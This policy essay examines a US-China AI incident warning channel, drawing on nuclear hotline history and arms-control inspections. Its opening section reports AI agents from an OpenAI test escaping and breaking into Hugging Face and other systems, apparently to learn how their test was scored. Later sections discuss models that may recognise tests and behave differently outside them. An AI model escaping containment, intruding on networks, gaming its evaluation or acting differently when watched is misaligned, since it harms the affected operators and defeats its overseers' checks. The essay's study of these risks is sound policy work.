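| The intruders are AI agents from an American company's test | OpenAI | Once OpenAI matched its own records to the intrusion |
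| The agents have stopped | OpenAI | After checks on every system they might have reached |
| They wanted to learn how the test was scored | Investigators | In August, after METR's investigation |

The best time for a first warning would have been when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Before that, Washington could have reported little more than a break-in at an American company, which is common. Waiting for an explanation of the agents' motive would have delayed the warning by weeks.

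The riskiest claim would have been that the agents had stopped. OpenAI would have relied on its own computers to check, and some of the agents had already been giving those computers commands. If Washington had told Beijing that the danger was over and more agents had then been found, Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the next message.

Washington would also have depended on OpenAI to come forward. A company in that position has reasons to wait, since its lawyers will worry that an early statement could be wrong or help someone sue. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI that November over the attack. Most of the delay in a real incident might therefore come before anyone in government made a call.

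Even an honest warning would have left a lot out. OpenAI and Washington would have wanted to hide how the agents escaped, because others could copy the method. They would probably also have concealed how good the model was at hacking, how the test was designed and any weaknesses that Hugging Face had not yet fixed. Washington could have shared less sensitive details, such as the internet addresses the agents used and when they were active, so that Chinese engineers could search their own records for them.

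Chinese companies would have urgently needed to know whether the agents had altered any of the models they publish on Hugging Face. They could have checked without Washington's help by comparing the files on the site with their own copies.

China did contribute to the defence, though not through any government. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to fight the attack with closed American models but was blocked by their safeguards. The team used an openly published Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg. That model was useful in July because Hugging Face could run it without Beijing's permission.

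### Telling an accident from an attack

China had little reason to see the July break-in as American aggression, because the victim was an American company. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese cloud provider, the case would have been much harder to judge, because American intelligence agencies hack Chinese networks and could easily blame a runaway test.

Chinese investigators could have looked at what the intruders searched for. AI agents trying to learn how a test is scored would have shown an unusual interest in evaluation software and perhaps little in military files. They might also have made little effort to hide, since nobody had told them to. But a skilled spy could imitate both behaviors, and some AI agents hide well.

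A denial from Washington would add little because the American official on the line might be sincere but not know whether an intelligence agency was involved, just as Soviet diplomats apparently knew little about Biopreparat.

The timing of the message might help more. A spying government wants to stay hidden, so it has a strong reason not to report an intrusion before its victim notices. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate operation. Suppose also that out of 100 accidents, Washington would warn Beijing first in 40 and explain itself only after a Chinese complaint in another 55. Out of 100 operations, it would warn first in four, perhaps because it expected discovery anyway, and claim an accident after a complaint in 90.

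The chance that the intrusion was an accident starts at 50 percent. It rises to about 91 percent (40 out of 44) if the warning comes first, and falls to about 38 percent (55 out of 145) if the same explanation, even in identical words, comes only after a complaint.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how quickly laboratories notice their own accidents. If Washington could warn first in only five accidents out of 100 and explained late in another 90, a late explanation would leave Beijing's estimate at 50 percent. To judge a late explanation, Chinese officials need some idea of how long OpenAI or Anthropic usually takes to discover that an agent has escaped. The Australian incident would be useful evidence of this, even though it did little harm.

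### Supporters, doubters and the chip controls

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was among the more hopeful observers in September. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That was a reasonable reading of the summit, but no meeting has been announced since, which counts against it.

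Shortly before the summit, OpenAI also called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The company knows better than most how an incident unfolds, but it has an interest in remedies that don't restrict its own AI development.

In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University accepted that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but she thought their belief in AI's value for global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her doubt is mostly about limits on AI, which would require much more of either government than a warning line would.

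Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different order to the Security Council that week. Roytburg reports that Amodei would start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify each other's promises, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, which are easier because they require no inspection. But without inspection, the receiver has little independent evidence to check an alert against.

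In the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, written after Shenzhen, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) called the September agreement a good first step. He noted that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The July break-in only partly supports his point. A warning to Beijing would not have prevented it, but neither would a rule that applied only at release, because the agents escaped during testing.

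In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips and signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement, Mao Ning said that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to China News Service. Caixin reported that by 24 November the United States had also put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, on its export blacklist.

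China Daily, a state newspaper, had complained in an editorial on 12 November that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. But Bessent had presented the talks as a way for competitors to manage shared risks, not as a sign of friendship. That aim is consistent with the export restrictions, since a country can want warning of a rival's accidents without wanting to sell it chips.

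The chip record is also more mixed than the editorial suggests. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, up to 75,000 each, but by July very few had arrived. Chinese customs was still blocking them in September, according to Stan. Beijing may have wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

As with the promise on military AI, there is no public sign that the channel has made Washington less careful about China or led it to drop safety rules at home. Trump had rejected new guardrails, citing competition, before the two sides announced the channel. His claim in November that he had agreed on joint safety rules is more worrying, because a voter or member of Congress who believed it might see less need for American rules.

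The controls could still damage the channel. China suspended the cyber working group in 2014. It has not publicly suspended the AI dialogue over the controls, but it could easily drop a round quietly if nobody has announced it. The two presidents extended the trade truce by two months, and it is now due to expire in January. Bessent and He will probably have to negotiate its renewal while they are still deciding who answers the AI line.

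## Keeping a channel from being mistaken for a safeguard

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 has no published rules on who answers it or what they must report. Washington has had a channel with such rules to Moscow since 1988. That channel's record suggests which rules are worth copying, and also shows that a line can pass every test while carrying almost no information.

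### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that Washington and Moscow each open a centre to watch around the clock for events that might start a nuclear crisis. The centres would also have discussed nuclear doctrine and helped manage incidents of nuclear terrorism. The agreement the governments signed in September 1987 was much narrower. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the centres mostly passed on notices required by other treaties, such as warnings of missile launches.

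These treaties specify which events require a notice. An American agency drafts each notice, and the centre's staff review it and send it in English within a set time, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. Watch officers also translate what arrives from Moscow and forward it to the agencies that need it. Ministers don't have to approve each message, because the governments approved the format during negotiations. Operators test the line every two hours.

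Between 2017 and 2022, the American centre handled almost 13,000 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In the same period it recorded only 26 notices about cybersecurity, the closest category it had to AI incidents. New START required notice of ordinary events, such as moving a missile into storage, but a computer intrusion is reported only if someone decides it deserves a message. An AI channel reserved for "serious" incidents would probably be used just as rarely. Neither government could then tell whether the other had had no accidents or had not reported them.

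The American centre's best-known message went out on 11 September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the military's own link to Moscow, and US forces were moving to a higher alert. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message probably helped, though Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day, so Moscow may not have needed much reassurance.

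In January 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers running Russia's early-warning system. When the officers detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian risk reduction centre would have delivered the notice. That seems likely, since the centre was part of the defence ministry.

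Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she has reason to think well of the system. But she and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental escalation. They add that any reduction in risk depends on who reads a message and how that person reacts.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the notices the treaty required. Later that year, officials told *Time* that Russian messages would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 number. The American centre was still working around the clock in December 2024 (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*). Operators on both sides also kept testing the line as before, so anyone who judged the channel by its test messages would have noticed no change.

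### Written triggers and named offices

The US and China could approve AI warnings in advance in the same way. They would list the events that require a message, and a duty officer would send one without asking a minister whether the event was serious enough.

The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from AI that would justify slowing development. This wording comes from a Chinese state television post, which contrasted such threats with mere technological competition. The phrase would leave too much to judgment if used to trigger warnings in an emergency. A better trigger would use questions an engineer can answer, such as whether an AI agent has run commands on computers its developer doesn't control, or whether any copy is still running that the developer can't find.

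A first message might include the time of discovery, the networks the agent reached, whether it is still active, and when the next message will come. Officers should be free to write "unknown" in any field so that they don't have to guess or delay the message.

The Norwegian case suggests sending the warning to whoever would otherwise raise the alarm. For AI, that is more likely to be the office that defends China's networks than its foreign ministry. Each government should list its contacts by post, with deputies, rather than by name, because officials change jobs.

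Triggers have drawbacks. Any threshold invites evasion, as Russia showed with its Zapad exercises. An AI company could similarly argue that a server it had rented counted as its own. Washington would also probably have to report embarrassing accidents more often than Beijing. It might still accept this to avoid Beijing discovering an American AI agent first and mistaking it for an attack.

### Drills and a log of missed calls

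Crisis lines can fail for technical, diplomatic or policy reasons, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022). It also says secure equipment is often so old that senior leaders text each other on commercial apps, which might not work in a crisis. Routine test messages detect only the technical faults.

An unannounced drill tests more of the system. Arden might send Belmar an exercise message at three in the morning, with a question that only a senior official may answer, and time the reply. Even 20 successes in 20 drills would leave some doubt. A line that failed 14 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 20, and Belmar would have had no reason to ignore the message in any of those drills.

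Shoker and colleagues also suggest table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. An exercise could have the Belmar team decide whether to believe Arden's warning. But each side would learn how the other makes decisions, which would help it plan a real attack, so both teams would hold something back.

Keeping a log of real calls would take less effort. Each government would record when it asked for a conversation, with whom, and how long the other side took to answer. The 2015 annex lets Beijing block a joint public account of such calls, but Washington doesn't need Beijing's permission to tell Congress how many went unanswered. It could do so in a closed session to avoid embarrassing Beijing. Officials might avoid calling to keep their figures from looking bad, so the log should also list incidents that justified a call but didn't lead to one.

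### Wording and expiry dates

A communiqué could state the limits of the incident channel, namely that neither government may inspect the other's systems and that a report sent through the channel does not show a system is safe. The 2015 hacking agreement needed a similar statement, because people soon read its narrow promise too broadly.

There is little evidence that such disclaimers change what leaders believe, and a rival might treat each excluded activity as permitted. The text would have to say that excluding an activity does not mean approving it. If Beijing refused to include that sentence, the White House could still put it in its own fact sheet.

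An emergency line costs so little that it should stay open by default, but the official judgment that it is dependable should expire. An expiry date on the channel itself would make both governments ask whether anyone had used it. But it would also let either of them demand something in return for renewal, and renewal would be hardest when relations were worst. If the judgment expired instead, Arden's navy might, for instance, be allowed to rely on the line to Belmar in its plans for two years, after which someone would have to produce new evidence that the line worked.

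### What inspectors add to a conversation

Even a very good channel gives a government only the other side's account. Checking that account takes a lot of work, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows.

The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each government declared how many it had and where they were. Inspectors counted the missiles at those sites, watched crews burn, crush or explode them, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

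For surprise visits, inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice but named the site only after they landed. Their hosts then had nine hours to take them there. American inspectors also watched a missile factory at Votkinsk continuously for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still built a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans measured vehicles leaving the gate and X-rayed some of the missiles.

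Inspectors could visit only the places the treaty covered. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had missiles of a banned type, which Moscow had supplied before signing the treaty and never mentioned. Inspections had ended years before Washington accused Russia of testing a new banned missile, so Washington had to rely on its own intelligence.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows what a government can lose when checks stop. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, but satellites alone could not show how many warheads each missile carried. When American inspectors visited a base, Russia had to declare the number on every missile there, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing,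 New START Treaty Is Working*.

Russia has not let American inspectors in since 2022, but it kept promising to respect the limits. For 2024, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale. But it thought Russia might have been slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year, and it could not certify compliance. Russia repeated its promise that December but declined to discuss the American concerns, so the promise did nothing to settle whether Russia had complied. The State Department acknowledged that inspections would also have left some uncertainty.

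### What outsiders could check about AI

No government has a comparable way to check another's AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how one might work for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared projects were what their owners said they were, and that there were no undeclared ones.

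Suppose Belmar declares a data centre with 20,000 chips. Power meter readings suggest that the chips ran at full load for 100 days, or two million chip-days, but Belmar's records account for only 1.4 million. The missing 600,000 chip-days could have kept 6,000 chips running for the whole period, so Arden has good reason to ask what they were used for.

Arden could also repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. If 5 percent of the pieces were false, 60 checks would catch at least one about 95 percent of the time. But this assumes that Belmar can't disguise the false pieces. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool such partial repeats among the unsolved problems.

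Evidence could come from six sources: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, outside sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The last three, which depend on people, could provide some assurance fairly soon. Cheaters could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until research advances.

| What Arden wants to know | How it might check | Main difficulty |
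|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips Belmar has | Sales records and inspections | Smuggled or secretly made chips |
| What a declared data centre did | Power meters, network taps, repeated samples | Much of the equipment is unbuilt or untested |
| Whether there is a hidden data centre | Tracking chips, satellites, insiders | Missing chips could be anywhere |
| What software a drone carries | Examining that drone | Belmar can change the software afterwards |
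| How a model will behave | Tests and records of past use | The model may behave differently outside tests |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because hidden data centres look hard to find. It also warns that highly capable AI might defeat the checks. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't resolve doubts about them, and inspectors to keep confirming that the chips are off. An idle chip is much easier to check than a busy one, but few governments would readily shut down data centres that had cost them billions.

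None of this would help much to verify promises about military AI, because a drone's software can run on a small computer that a count of data centre chips would miss. Obeying a rule on training also doesn't make a model safe. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could prove a model stayed below a limit on computing power without showing that the limit addressed the danger.

### When a check finds nothing

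Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Before 1991, inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check that the uranium fuel Iraq had declared was still there, and each time they found it. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

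The inspectors accounted for the fuel again in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. By then Iraq had begun a crash plan to turn that fuel into a weapon. The wider programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 war and had to admit inspectors with far greater powers. The earlier inspectors had reported correctly on the fuel, but any government that took this as proof that Iraq had no weapons programme was wrong. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules. Countries that accepted them had to give inspectors more information and wider access.

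Tests of AI models can create the same misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed risks including misalignment, the possibility that its models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. The company acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

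This was a fairly light review by METR's standards, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Even so, the reviewers saw examples missing from the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. If US officials sent their Chinese counterparts a summary of an American laboratory's tests, the Chinese officials would know less than METR did and have more reason to suspect omissions. A reassuring result would also go out of date quickly if it depended on what the model couldn't yet do.

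Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing AI safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Governments could still usefully exchange test results if they included the methods, the model version and the known gaps. Without those details, the recipient would learn little more from a passed test than from a signed statement.

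### Dropping a precaution

The most direct remedy is a rule that no government drops a precaution because of talks alone. Before Arden cancelled a patrol, its navy would list the evidence for doing so and cross out anything that depended on Belmar's word. If nothing was left, the patrol would continue, as it should have after the signature in the earlier calculation.

Under the 1987 treaty, the United States destroyed its own missiles over three years while its inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy more than twice as many. At each stage, Washington could compare what it was giving up with what its inspectors had seen, and it kept its long-range nuclear forces throughout.

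The rule would cost money and sometimes preserve a useless precaution. Leaders also trade precautions for other things, as Washington appears to have done when it held back technology controls to protect its trade truce with Beijing. The rule should allow such bargains but require leaders to record them as deliberate concessions. Otherwise, the next official who reads the file might think the danger had passed.

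### Candour, deadlock and suspicion

Publicity can make officials less candid. American and Soviet admirals admitted mistakes to each other partly because the press would not find out. But Congress can learn how many calls Chinese officials answered without being told what was said.

When evidence is secret, an outsider might examine it and publish only the conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The first results show the value and limits of this arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative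 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal, but readers still had to rely on its judgment. Washington and Beijing would struggle to find an evaluator that both trusted this much.

Demands for verification can also prevent talks from starting. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI dialogue to remain a regular exchange of technical practice, with red lines considered only after some trust has returned. Going without verification is sensible for a warning line, which needs no inspectors as long as nobody relies on it for protection, but it would be a mistake for a deal that required American companies to slow down because Chinese companies had promised to.

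Governments that demand inspections don't always want to be inspected themselves. In 1987 Washington proposed very intrusive inspections for the missile treaty, then retreated when Moscow proved willing to accept them, partly because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their secret sites. In the AI talks, Beijing may be the first to ask for inspections. The Chinese television post suggested that Washington should subject its own companies to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress notes that an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

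Precautions can look hostile too, though some hardly need to. A country threatens nobody by repairing its software, preparing backup networks or watching its own AI agents. But chip controls are meant to hold China back, and no explanation will make them look harmless in Beijing. Washington has to decide whether their benefits justify the extra suspicion.

Governments can also keep a precaution in place while avoiding new provocations. When Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special duty at the start of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States left its own alert level unchanged and postponed a missile test. Over the following year, it sent Russia 1,182 notices under New START and received 891 from Russia.
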